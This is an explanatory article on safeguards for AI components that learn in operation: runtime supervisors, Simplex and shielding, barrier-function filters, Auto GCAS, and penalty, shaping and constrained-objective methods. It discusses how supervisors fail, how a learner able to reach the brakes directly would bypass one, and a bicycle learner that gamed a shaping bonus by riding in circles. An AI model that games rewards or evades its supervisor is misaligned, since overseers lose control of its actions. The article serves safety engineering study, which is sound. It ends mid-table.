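# Safety supervisors and safety objectives for AI components that learn in operation

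## What it means for a component to learn in operation

Learning in operation is any change in an AI component's parameters, memory or rules that comes from experience after deployment and alters its later behaviour. Engineers train and test most machine-learning components, then leave them unchanged. A component that keeps changing poses a problem wherever mistakes can injure people or break things, because the version in use becomes less like the version the engineers tested. Researchers have proposed two main safeguards. One is a safety supervisor, a separate mechanism that monitors the component and can block, alter or replace its actions. The other is a safety objective, which makes safety part of the learning goal so that training pushes the component towards safe behaviour.

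Official definitions are narrower. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an international standard, uses "continuous", "continual" and "lifelong" learning as synonyms for incremental training while a system is operating. The *Concept Paper*, machine learning guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), distinguishes online learning, in which data from operation keep changing the model's parameters, from offline learning, in which the model is frozen once development ends.

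Both definitions depend on training, so they exclude a system that stores notes without changing its parameters. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, describes how the chatbot Claude stores facts about a user in a separate database and looks them up later, while its weights (the numbers that set the strength of the connections in a neural network) stay frozen after release. The article does not count this as learning. For safety purposes, a wider definition that includes stored notes is more useful, because if a note changes how a system behaves, earlier tests did not cover the new behaviour, even if the weights are the same.

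### Frozen models, retraining and adjustable settings

A hospital delivery robot might be trained to drive on dry vinyl, only for the hospital to lay carpet in one wing later. If its software stays the same, the robot will go on braking and turning as before, perhaps badly. *A Systems Theoretic Approach to Online Machine Learning* (2024) traces this weakness to an assumption behind offline learning. Because all the training data exist before deployment, offline learning depends on the training and deployment environments being nearly identical. A frozen model can become dangerous when its environment changes, but its rule for turning readings into actions is still the one that passed the tests, and an engineer can reproduce the fault in the laboratory.

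The makers might instead collect a month of driving data from the carpeted wing, train a new version at their own site, test it and release it. This is periodic retraining followed by release. Experience still shapes the robot's behaviour, but every robot runs a fixed version between releases, and a person decides when to release the next one. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) call this practice "train-then-fix" in *Position*, which argues for learning after deployment. They grant that retraining can amount to continual learning once the system itself decides when to retrain.

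Behdin and colleagues count Cursor Tab, a tool that predicts a programmer's next edit, as an example of continual learning. The tool receives new models throughout the day, and it takes one and a half to two hours to release a model and gather the data for the next update. It would be just as reasonable to call this very fast retraining. The safety question is whether a new version has to pass any test before it first acts.

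Adaptation within a fixed range is a borderline case. The robot might have a single setting for tyre grip, which its software moves between two limits according to how much the wheels slip. This parameter does change with experience, but the designers chose the limits and can test the robot across the whole range before release. In a footnote, Behdin and colleagues similarly allow a learner that stays very close to a single fixed behaviour to be treated as having stopped learning, which suits deployments where a range of performance is acceptable. The exemption depends on how well the team can test the range. They can cover the range of one setting, but when several thousand settings change together, they learn little about the combinations from the limits on each one, so such a system should be classed as one that learns.

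### Why people want it, and why it troubles safety engineering

The most obvious reason to want a component to learn in operation is wear. Even an industrial arm that repeats one task all day loses accuracy as its joints degrade. Surroundings can also differ from those in training, since makers train many robots in simulation, where friction, mass and inertia are hard to model precisely. Users have different preferences too. One ward may want the robot to stay close to the wall, while another may want it to leave the handrail clear. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) lists personalisation among the possible benefits of continual learning for language models, along with more current knowledge and better adaptation to changing situations.

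Behdin and colleagues also address the objection that a fixed system is safer because engineers can test it exhaustively and catalogue its failures. They reply that a fixed system in a changing world either degrades or needs people to intervene, and that both carry risks. This shows that fixed systems have risks, but not that learning systems have fewer. Their case also depends on a trustworthy signal of good and bad performance remaining available in deployment. They concede that a degraded sensor can give a learner misleading readings, so the wear that makes learning attractive can also corrupt what the component learns.

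Safety evidence applies to a specific version of a component, which is a problem if the component keeps learning in operation. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) describes this problem for language models. After release, a model accumulates a benchmark report, a red-team review (an organised attempt to make it misbehave), integration tests and, increasingly, an outside sign-off. Each of these refers to a specific set of stored numbers, and if the numbers change, the documents no longer describe the model in use. The paper therefore identifies lost certification, rather than computing time, as the main constraint on learning in deployment. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) raises the same difficulty for machines that act in the physical world, where a certificate for a pre-deployment snapshot fits poorly with a system that changes afterwards.

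*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) points out that a safety claim can lapse without an obvious failure. A delivery robot that has learned to brake a little later may run for months before someone steps out of a doorway too close for it to stop. Until then, its record looks better than before because it delivers faster.

Better performance is weak evidence of safety. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which deals with the internal simulators that some machines use to predict the results of their actions, separates adapting a system from establishing whether the adapted system can inherit an earlier safety claim. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) stresses that even a well-meant update can do damage, most notably through catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new erases an earlier skill. A robot that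 learns to handle carpet, for example, may get worse on wet tile. An attacker who can influence the data a system learns from can also steer its behavior.

The University of York's *Handling change during operation*, part of its guidance on robots and autonomous systems, advises builders in general terms to ensure a safe response to changes during operation, and gives adaptation through learning as an example. EASA has so far left online learning outside the scope of its guidance.

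### The delivery robot and its supervisor

Suppose now that the hospital robot does learn in operation. The component that changes is its driving software, which is called the learner. Many such learners use reinforcement learning, which means learning by trial and error from a score called the reward. The robot might gain points for a prompt delivery and lose some for jolting the parcel. Its policy is the rule that turns what it senses into what it does, and it learns by changing the policy to increase the total reward over time. To find a better policy, the robot has to try actions whose results are uncertain, such as braking slightly later than usual. This is called exploration, and it is the part of learning most likely to hurt someone when the robot is moving among patients and trolleys.

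Distribution shift is a mismatch between the situations in the training data and those a system meets in use. It can come from a change in the environment, such as new carpet, or from the system's own learning. A robot that has learned to take corners faster reaches positions and speeds that it seldom reached before and that its makers may never have tested.

The supervisor is separate from the learning component and does not learn. One part, the monitor, detects danger from the robot's speed and its distance to the nearest obstacle. When it does, the other part hands control to a fallback, which is a simpler, trusted controller or action. Here the fallback is a routine that cuts the motors and brakes in a straight line.

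For the supervisor to work, it must step in while the fallback can still prevent harm. The states from which it can do so form the safe set. For a robot that has only to stop before an obstacle, the set is easy to write down. If v is the speed, t the delay before the brakes bite, μ the grip between tyre and floor, and g the acceleration due to gravity, the robot needs a distance of

vt + v²/(2μg)

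to stop, and it is in the safe set as long as the obstacle is further away than that. At 1.5 metres per second, with a delay of a tenth of a second and a grip of 0.5, it needs about 0.38 metres. On a wet floor with a grip of 0.15 it needs about 0.91. An obstacle 0.6 metres ahead is harmless in the first case and too close in the second, although the robot, its speed and its brakes are the same. A supervisor that still assumes dry vinyl will let the robot drive on.

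Setting the supervisor to assume the worst floor everywhere would avoid that error but reduce performance. *What, Indeed, is an Achievable Provable Guarantee for Learning-Enabled Safety Critical Systems* (Bensalem, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes the extreme case, in which a monitor is so restrictive that every input triggers a warning, and the system is safe but performs badly. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) reports three measures that Guerin and colleagues devised for judging a monitor within the system around it: the safety it adds, the hazard that remains, and the availability lost through needless interventions. The remaining hazard is part of what engineers call residual risk, the risk left when the safeguards work as designed.

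The alternative to overruling the learner is to change its training objective. A safety-shaped objective includes penalties, constraints or stability conditions meant to steer the learner towards safe behaviour. In its simplest form, the robot's score at each moment becomes r − λc, where r is the ordinary reward, c measures danger (for example, speed close to a person) and λ sets how much danger counts. A fast delivery can outweigh a near miss if λ is small, and the best policy may be to stay in the charging dock if λ is very large.

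### Where a safeguard can act

A safeguard can act on each action, on each update, or on the objective that produces the updates. The braking supervisor acts on each action, many times a second. Some supervisors, called safety filters or shields, check every proposed action before the robot carries it out and replace the unsafe ones. Others, following the Simplex architecture, switch from an advanced controller to a basic one when danger is near. Neither kind requires a model of how the learner works or an explanation of why it changed. However, both respond only to the current situation, and they may have to correct the same unsafe behavior hundreds of times a day.

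A safeguard on updates works more slowly. The robot might gather experience during the day and compute a new policy at night, and an update gate would then hold the new policy back until it passes a set of checks. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* asks that updated models remain versioned and traceable, with evidence that capability and residual risk are still acceptable, but it does not demand full recertification after every observation. A difficulty particular to gates is that a hundred small changes, each harmless by itself, can add up to a large one. *Where Did the Update Go?* (2026), which covers certificates for single model updates, points out that these help a continually changing system only if they compose, so that a bound on each step yields a bound on the whole sequence.

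Shaping the objective comes earliest. Once λ and c are in the score, they influence every update and, through the updates, every action, including actions in situations that no supervisor's designer foresaw. But the penalty in r − λc only discourages unsafe actions, so the robot could still hit someone before it learns not to.

### Four views

Designers can use all of these safeguards together, and many do, but there is disagreement about which one the safety argument should mainly rely on. One view is that a trusted supervisor is enough. The learner may change in any way, because a small mechanism that engineers can check thoroughly will override its unsafe actions. Another view is that safety should be part of the learner's objective, because otherwise the learner will keep attempting actions that its safeguards have to block. A third view combines the two by having the learner train on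 every override, so that it should need fewer of them over time. The most cautious view is that no change to the learner should take effect until a person or a procedure has checked it.

These views differ on a few questions of fact. One is whether a supervisor designed around the ways a learner fails at first will still protect against the other ways it may later fail. Another, raised by the wet floor, is whether a supervisor can have good enough information, about grip or anything else, to tell a safe state from a dangerous one. For safety-shaped objectives, a guarantee about the policy at the end of training may not hold for the policies the robot uses along the way. This reasoning also grew up around machines with speeds, distances and brakes, and it is much less clear what the safe set or the fallback would be for a language model that keeps changing.

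## The view that a trusted supervisor is enough

A trusted supervisor is attractive mainly because it reduces verification work. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) points out that verifying the supervisor gets no harder as the controller it oversees grows more complex, and that engineers need not repeat the verification when that controller changes.

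The alternative is to verify the learner itself, which is very hard. In commercial aviation, engineers have to guard against any failure likely to occur more than about once in a billion flight hours. Nobody can fly a neural network for that long to count its failures, and methods for proving properties of neural networks do not yet scale to the large ones that drive cars. Even if a team managed such a proof, it would no longer hold after the network's next update. A supervisor that brakes before a wall may need only a few lines of arithmetic, which are much easier to verify.

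### From Simplex to shielding

The idea goes back to the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. According to Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, its original purpose was to let engineers test new, complex controllers on safety-critical machines and update control software while the machines were running. Simplex was applied to machine learning only later.

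*A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2017) describes the classic design, in which engineers certify the basic controller and the decision module that switches between controllers, but not the advanced controller. The module switches to the basic controller if the machine could leave its safe region before the next check.

Aerospace engineers call this kind of protection runtime assurance. The supervised controller can be a neural network, conventional software or a human pilot. The standards body ASTM has published a standard for using the method in unmanned aircraft. Researchers in reinforcement learning, including Alshiekh and colleagues in 2018, call the supervisor a shield and also run it during training, so that the learner can explore without carrying out the unsafe actions it proposes. Work on the architecture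 continues, and *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* proposes a Simplex layer for vehicles and drones that use large general-purpose models.

The Robotarium, a robotics laboratory that anyone can use over the internet, applies this idea to unverified code. Users upload their own programs to drive small wheeled robots around a shared arena of 12 by 14 feet. Verifying each program would take the staff too long, so they rely on a filter between the code and the wheels, which prevents collisions and otherwise follows the user's commands as closely as possible. A supervisor that can handle programs its designers have never seen should also be able to handle a learner that changes during operation. But the laboratory is an easy setting, because a motion-capture system tracks the robots and their movements are simple enough for engineers to work out the safe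 states in advance.

### One control cycle

Suppose a car of 1,000 kg is travelling at 20 metres per second (72 km/h) towards a stationary obstacle, and its brakes can exert a force of 8,000 newtons. To stop the car, the brakes must remove its kinetic energy, mv²/2, where m is the mass and v the speed. A braking force F acting over a distance d removes Fd, so the stopping distance is

d = mv²/(2F) = (1,000 × 20²)/(2 × 8,000) = 25 metres.

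The supervisor has to intervene before the gap falls below 25 metres plus a margin. If it checks the car ten times a second, the car covers 2 metres between checks. If the brakes also take 0.2 seconds to take effect, the car covers another 4 metres before it starts to slow. The margin at this speed must be at least 6 metres, before any allowance for errors in measuring the gap.

This example of one cycle ignores the brake delay. The gap is 26 metres, and the learner proposes to hold its speed for the next tenth of a second. The monitor predicts that this would leave a gap of 24 metres at the same speed. The decision logic then tests whether the fallback, full braking, could still stop the car from there. It could not, because it needs 25 metres. The supervisor therefore discards the proposal and brakes now, and the car stops with a metre to spare. If the gap had been 40 metres, the same proposal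 would have left a gap of 38, and the supervisor would have passed it on unchanged.

The supervisor has to test the predicted state. At 26 metres the car is still in the safe set, so a supervisor that tested only the current state would let it continue, and one cycle later the brakes could no longer stop it in time.

The proof that the supervisor works begins with the car in the safe set. In each cycle, either the learner's action keeps the car in the set or the supervisor applies the fallback, which also keeps it there, so the car never leaves. The proof doesn't depend on how the learner chose its action, which is why advocates say that the learner can change freely. If the learner starts driving at 30 metres per second, the stopping distance rises to about 56 metres, but the supervisor calculates that from the measured speed with the same formula.

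Few machines have a safe set that fits in one formula. Engineers can try to compute the set before deployment, but this becomes intractable as the number of variables grows. They can also have the supervisor simulate the fallback from the predicted state in every cycle and accept the learner's action only if the simulation ends in a safe state. That state might be a standstill for a car or a circular holding pattern for an aeroplane. Simulation suits complex machines better, but its errors grow as it runs further ahead.

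Simulation also removes the need for a trustworthy fallback. The supervisor can store the last escape plan that passed its check and follow it if the fallback fails to produce a new one. Even a neural network can then propose the escape plans, as long as a trusted monitor checks each one.

### Switching and minimal correction

A Simplex supervisor either passes the learner's action or switches to the fallback. Engineers can check this logic easily, but it can make the car brake as hard as possible at the last moment. If the supervisor then returns control as soon as the danger has passed, the learner may head for the boundary again, and rapid switching wears out the brakes. Designers can reduce the switching by keeping the fallback in control until a separate condition holds, such as a clear road ahead. Nesti and colleagues also warn that alternating between two controllers can make a machine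 unstable unless designers handle the handovers carefully.

The other method, minimal correction, changes the learner's action only as much as safety requires. Designers first choose a barrier function, h, which gives every state a number that is positive inside the safe set, zero on its boundary and negative outside. For the car, h can be the gap minus the stopping distance, or the number of metres to spare. In each cycle, the filter picks the action closest to the learner's proposal among those that meet the barrier condition:

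h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) h(current state)

The current state is the car's gap and speed now. The next state is the gap and speed that the monitor predicts for the end of the cycle if the car carries out the action. γ (gamma), a number above 0 and no greater than 1, is the largest share of the spare distance that the car may use up in one cycle. If γ is 0.1, at least 90 per cent must remain. If the spare distance is not negative at the start, it can shrink towards zero but can never become negative. Hobbs and colleagues give the equivalent condition for continuous time, in which h may fall quickly when the state is deep inside the safe set but may not fall at all when the state is on the boundary.

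At a gap of 40 metres and a speed of 20 metres per second, the car has 15 metres to spare, so the condition requires at least 13.5 metres to spare at the end of the cycle. Holding the speed would leave only 13, so the filter brakes, but only at about 2 metres per second squared, a quarter of the maximum. The table compares the two methods at several gaps. In each case the car is travelling at 20 metres per second, the learner proposes to hold that speed, and γ is 0.1.

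| Gap (m) | Distance to spare, h (m) | Braking under switching (m/s²) | Braking under minimal correction (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 15 | 0 | 2.0 |
| 30 | 5 | 0 | 6.0 |
| 26 | 1 | 8.0 | 7.6 |

Designers can use γ to trade early, gentle braking for late, hard braking. For a car travelling at a steady 20 metres per second, the filter begins to act at 45 metres if γ is 0.1 and at 27 metres if γ is 1. The switching supervisor also steps in at 27 metres. Hobbs and colleagues simulated a vehicle under a constant command to accelerate towards an obstacle. The two methods allowed nearly the same range of positions and speeds, though minimal correction was slightly more cautious.

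Minimal correction works only if there is always an available action that meets the condition. For the car, full braking always meets it, because braking shortens the gap and the stopping distance by the same amount, which leaves h unchanged. For more complicated machines, the hardest part of the method is finding a function h that has this property without ruling out most of the useful states.

### A supervisor in service

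The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) has flown on the US Air Force's F-16s since 2014. It supervises a human controller, the pilot, whom engineers cannot formally verify either. The system guards against controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. DefenceTalk reports that the Air Force's F-16s had 34 of these crashes between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

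Auto GCAS works like the braking test, but with a pull-up instead of braking. It repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would take if it rolled its wings level and pulled up at five times the force of gravity. It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain and flies the manoeuvre if the path comes too close to the ground.

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft level and pulled it up, recovering it less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The student regained consciousness during the manoeuvre and pulled harder himself, according to *Auto GCAS*, a web page by Lockheed Martin, one of the system's developers. Popular Science, citing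 the Air Force, reports two more rescues of unconscious F-16 pilots, about six months apart over Nevada.

Lockheed Martin counts 12 aircraft and 13 pilots saved in all, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. The web pages are undated, so one count may be older. Both organisations helped to develop the system, and neither page gives the number of crashes it failed to prevent. The evidence for individual rescues is stronger than for an overall success rate, because an unconscious pilot could not have started the recovery.

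The laboratory also says that the system can prevent 98 per cent of deaths from such crashes. That is excellent protection for a pilot, who may need it once in a career. A learner that explores may need its supervisor far more often. If the learner creates one dangerous situation a day and the supervisor handles 98 of every 100, the supervisor will fail about once every fifty days. The remaining risk depends on how often the learner gets into danger as well as on the supervisor's success rate, so that rate alone cannot establish that a machine is safe. Hobbs and colleagues say that runtime assurance should add to engineers' confidence in the main controller, not replace it.

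### What the argument assumes

In the proof, nothing gets past the supervisor. In practice, accidents remain possible wherever one of the proof's assumptions is false.

The most basic assumption is that the supervisor's model of the machine is correct. Worn brakes can make the model wrong, as the wet floor did for the delivery robot. If the car's brakes exert only 6,000 newtons and the supervisor, whose model still uses 8,000, begins to brake at 25 metres, the car will hit the obstacle at 10 metres per second. Engineers can design for a stated range of braking forces, but this protects the car only while the real force stays in that range, and a range that was right at release may become outdated.

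The supervisor also needs adequate sensor data. It cannot brake for an obstacle that its sensors have not detected, and faulty readings can make its fallback action dangerous. If an aircraft's navigation system misreports which way is up, Auto GCAS could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Its designers therefore added monitors for the equipment it depends on, and the system does not act while any of that equipment has failed. This removes that danger but leaves the pilot without protection until the fault clears.

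A fallback has to work in every situation where the supervisor may need it, including those with more than one danger. For example, a low-flying aircraft that dives to avoid another aircraft could hit the ground. Designers can build one supervisor that handles both dangers together, but this costs more and takes longer. They can instead keep separate supervisors and rank the dangers, but then avoiding the most urgent one may mean breaching another limit, such as by entering a no-fly zone.

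A machine can also be unsafe even when each of its components has its own supervisor. Phan and colleagues illustrate this with a rover that must never run out of power. When the battery is low, the mission planner's fallback sends the rover back to the last charging station. The rover will reach the station only if it takes an energy-efficient route, which the advanced navigation controller does not guarantee. Phan and colleagues therefore make the navigation software switch to its own fallback at the same time.

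A neural network's output may also occasionally arrive late, because the hardware and software that run it are built to be fast on average. The supervisor can treat a late output as a missing one and use the fallback, but its own checks must always finish on time. Nesti and colleagues arrange this by dividing one chip between two isolated systems. The neural network runs on one under an ordinary operating system. The monitor and the fallback run on the other, which can use an operating system designed to meet deadlines.

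The same division helps prevent the neural network from bypassing the supervisor. Sensing, steering and braking belong to the trusted side, so the network can only send requests. If it could control the brakes directly, the proof would not apply, because it covers only actions that pass through the supervisor. The F-16 is a deliberate exception, since pilots can override Auto GCAS or turn it off. The Air Force can reasonably give a trained pilot that power, but a supervisor would not be effective if the learner it supervises could switch it off.

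### The cost in performance

People may stop tolerating a supervisor that intervenes too often. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. Its designers required the system first to do no harm, second not to interfere with the pilot, and only third to prevent collisions.

In a 1995 study, researchers had pilots dive towards the ground at various angles and speeds and pull up when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out when an automatic pull-up would feel like interference. Based on the results, the designers treated an automatic pull-up as acceptable if it began less than 1.5 seconds before it would be too late. An earlier pull-up would have left a larger safety margin, but it might have saved fewer pilots because more of them would have turned the system off.

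A supervisor can keep a self-driving car safe and still prevent it from finishing its journey. Perception Simplex is a supervisor that guards against obstacles the car's neural network misses. It runs a conventional algorithm on readings from a lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light. Its designers can prove that the algorithm detects any obstacle whose height y, at a distance x, satisfies y ≥ kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm's settings. The further away an obstacle is, the taller it must be for detection to be guaranteed. From this the designers calculate the highest speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the supervisor ignores lanes and can only respond by braking to a full stop, so a car parked in the next lane can end the journey.

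In *Synergistic Simplex*, which Sha co-authored, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) try to reduce this drawback by letting the two sides share information. The supervisor uses the neural network's estimate of where the lanes are. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane and ignores anything further away. In turn, when the supervisor rejects an action, it sends the driving software the limits that the action broke and lets it propose a safe action before the fallback takes over.

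They tested the use of lane information in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each design in each scenario. They simulated the neural network missing an obstacle by recording its controls on an empty road and replaying them with an obstacle present. When the obstacle stood in the next lane, close to the car's path, the unsupervised network completed all ten runs, in about 10.5 seconds each. Perception Simplex completed one run, and the new design completed seven, in about 15 seconds each. When the obstacle stood in the car's own lane, the unsupervised network hit it every time. Both supervised designs stopped without a collision, which ended each run before the car finished the route.

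They had to test the other link in a different simulator, because the first driving network could not accept limits from outside. In 29 of 39 runs, the car found another way past the obstacle and finished. No test combined the two links in one car, and ten runs per scenario is a small sample. The trials also assumed stationary obstacles, working sensors and correct lane detection.

The assumption about lanes matters most for a car that keeps learning. Bansal and colleagues compare it to assuming that the brakes work, since a car that misjudges its lane is dangerous with or without a supervisor, but the comparison is only partly convincing. In the new design, unlike in Perception Simplex, a lane error can stop the supervisor from braking for an obstacle ahead, because the supervisor may wrongly place the obstacle in the next lane and only release the throttle.

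Bansal and colleagues calculate this added risk for the case where lane detection and obstacle detection fail together. Let f₁ be the chance that the lane error alone leads to unsafe driving, f₂ the chance that the missed obstacle does so without a supervisor, and f₃ the chance that the lane error misleads the supervisor. The risk is f₁ under Perception Simplex and f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) under the new design. They call the increase marginal, but its size depends on these three probabilities. With illustrative values of 0.1 for f₁, 0.8 for f₂ and 0.5 for f₃, the risk rises from 10 to 46 per cent, compared with 82 per cent for a car with no supervisor.

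They let the supervisor use the network's lane estimates because, in their analysis, lane detection is independent of obstacle detection, which the supervisor backs up. They exclude any output that obstacle detection depends on, because one fault could then cause errors in both the network and its supervisor. It is unclear whether this independence lasts as the network keeps learning. Once the supervisor uses the lane estimates, engineers also have to check that the safety argument still holds whenever they retrain that part of the network.

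## The view that safety belongs in what the learner optimises

A supervisor does not change the learner's objective. If a delivery robot is rewarded only for speed, taking a blind corner fast scores well, and the robot may keep proposing it however often the supervisor brakes. Each time, the supervisor could fail because a brake is worn or an obstacle goes undetected. Advocates of safety objectives would rather change the reward so that taking the corner fast no longer scores well.

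A supervisor with the success rate claimed for Auto GCAS would fail about once every fifty days if its learner got into danger daily. If a better objective cut the dangerous situations to one every hundred days, the same supervisor would fail about once every 5,000 days, or nearly 14 years, provided it handled the remaining situations equally well.

An objective can also help where a supervisor has no particular action to forbid or no good fallback. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) give the example of wear on a robot's parts or its surroundings. No single movement does the damage, so there may be none to forbid, and they argue that the robot then has to learn to avoid the hazard. Fallbacks are usually controllers designed by traditional methods, but Zhou, Oguz and colleagues (2020) point out in *A General Framework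 to Increase Safety of Learning Algorithms for Dynamical Systems* that engineers often turn to learning because a machine is too complex for those methods.

How much safety an objective provides depends on the method, especially on whether its guarantee covers only the final policy or every policy the learner tries while learning.

### Penalties

The simplest method subtracts a penalty P from the score for each crash. Suppose a shortcut through a busy ward saves time worth g points and leads to a crash with probability p. On average, taking it changes the score by g − pP, so the best policy avoids it only if

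pP > g.

For a gain of 1 point and a crash probability of 0.001, the penalty has to be above 1,000.

Designers rarely know p, and it differs from one shortcut to the next. A penalty of 1,500 deters the robot from taking the shortcut above, where the average penalty per use is 1.5 points, but not one half as dangerous, where it is only 0.75. A robot that took the second shortcut twenty times a day would crash about once every hundred days and still maximise its score. A very large penalty, on the other hand, can keep the robot in its dock. If a delivery earns 10 points and even the safest route has a crash probability of 0.0001, any penalty above 100,000 makes the average score for a delivery negative.

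The learner also has to discover the penalty, and if only crashes are penalised, it can do so only by crashing. The robot has a 37 per cent chance of taking the first shortcut 1,000 times without an accident. Until the first crash, every trip is evidence that the shortcut is worth a point, and raising the penalty changes nothing because the robot has never received it. Designers therefore often penalise warning signs as well. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) assigns a cost of 1 to every step on which the robot is closer to an obstacle than a danger distance. That distance is greater than the collision distance, so the robot gets a signal before it hits anything.

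A penalty guarantees only that the policy with the highest expected score will avoid any shortcut for which pP is greater than g. The learner may never find that policy, and the policies it tries during the search can be as dangerous as they would be without the penalty.

### Potential-based shaping

Designers can also add points for good behaviour, but a badly chosen bonus can make a worse policy score highest. Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe an experiment in which Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a learner to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, because each lap earned the bonus again.

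Klassen's slides present a remedy from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and the learner receives an extra reward for each move from a state s to the next state s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. The learner multiplies each future reward by γ once for every step until that reward arrives. This γ is unrelated to the γ in the barrier condition.

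With no discounting (γ = 1), suppose that the cyclist passes through states with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 on the way to the goal. Each step forward earns 3 points and each step back costs 3, so a lap that ends where it began earns nothing. The same cancellation happens with discounting. Over a journey of n steps, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

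All the intermediate terms cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state. Shaping therefore shifts the expected score of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best.

This is a limitation for safety. Suppose the hospital robot's designer gives high potentials to states far from people and low ones to states near them. Without discounting, the robot loses points as it speeds towards a patient and regains them all as it pulls away, so the near miss leaves its total from shaping unchanged. Shaping doesn't penalise a collision that ends the journey either. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the potential must be zero in every state where an episode can end, so a crash and a safe arrival receive the same total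 from shaping. They conclude that any incentive to end at the goal has to come from the original reward. The same must be true of any incentive not to end in a crash.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of addition to the reward may change which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the task. A designer whose original reward ignores patients needs the best policy to change, and so has to use a term outside the potential form, such as a penalty.

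Potential-based shaping can speed up learning. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* proves that a learner with shaping makes the same updates as a learner without shaping that starts with the potential added to its estimate of each action's value. The potential therefore works like a first guess that experience gradually overwrites. A low potential near the stairs might keep an inexperienced robot away from them for a while, but is not guaranteed to.

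Even the gain in speed depends on the learner's initial estimates. Müller and Kudenko gave a learner the theoretically ideal potential for crossing a 25-by-25 grid. It learned quickly when its initial estimates were all 0.01, but when they were all 1 or all −1, it had still not settled on a good route after 100,000 training steps.

### Limits on average cost

With a penalty, the designer has to decide how many points a crash is worth. It is often easier to say how much danger is tolerable, for example an average of one near miss per shift. A Markov decision process is the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task, made up of states, actions, the probabilities of moving between states, and rewards. A constrained Markov decision process adds a separate cost signal and a limit, d:

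maximise J(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J(π) is the expected total reward under the policy π, and J_C(π) is the expected total cost.

The usual way to solve this is the Lagrangian method, which turns the limit back into a penalty with an adjustable size:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

Training changes the policy to raise L. Between policy updates, a second rule adjusts λ, the Lagrange multiplier, with a step size η:

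new λ = max(0, λ + η(J_C(π) − d))

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes λ as a learned price for breaking the constraint. Suppose the limit is one near miss per shift, λ is 2 and η is 0.5. If the robot averages three near misses, λ rises to 3, which increases the penalty for each near miss. If the robot then becomes more cautious and averages half a near miss, λ falls to 2.75.

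Stooke and colleagues cite proofs that, under certain assumptions, the method converges to the best policy that stays within the limit. *Lagrangian or Lyapunov?* (2026) lists two standard assumptions: costs have an upper bound, and at least one policy meets every limit with some margin. The second can fail in practice, for example when a corridor is so crowded that no policy can keep near misses to one per shift. λ then keeps rising, and the robot still breaks the limit despite a very large penalty.

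These proofs are about where training ends. They also rely on λ changing more slowly than the policy, so the robot may go through many unsafe policies before λ is high enough. After that, λ can overshoot. It is a running total of past violations, so it keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, and it may be far too high by the time the cost has come down. The robot then becomes overcautious, λ slowly falls, and the robot becomes unsafe again.

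Stooke and colleagues reduce these swings by making λ respond to the current violation and its rate of change as well as to the total. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adds a running estimate of the disturbances that cause the swings, though its learners still often broke the limit during training.

The update rule also explains why the guarantee is about averages. If λ starts at zero, each episode k adds at least η times its excess cost, C_k − d, so after K episodes

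average excess ≤ λ/(ηK).

If λ stays bounded, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero as K grows. But the excess is negative in careful episodes, so a run of them can offset a violent one.

Stooke and colleagues also describe Constrained Policy Optimization, which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017 and which comes closer to covering every update. It keeps each new policy close to the previous one, which makes it possible to bound how much the expected cost can rise. The limit, which is still on the average cost, then nearly holds after each update. However, each update takes more computation, and in one comparison on simulated tasks the simpler Lagrangian algorithms did as well or better.

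### Limits on rare disasters

An average shows little about how the cost is distributed. Suppose a near miss costs 1 and a serious crash costs 1,000. A robot that has one near miss every shift then has the same average cost per shift as a robot that has no near misses but has a serious crash once every 1,000 shifts.

| Measure | One near miss every shift | One crash in 1,000 shifts |
|---|---|---|
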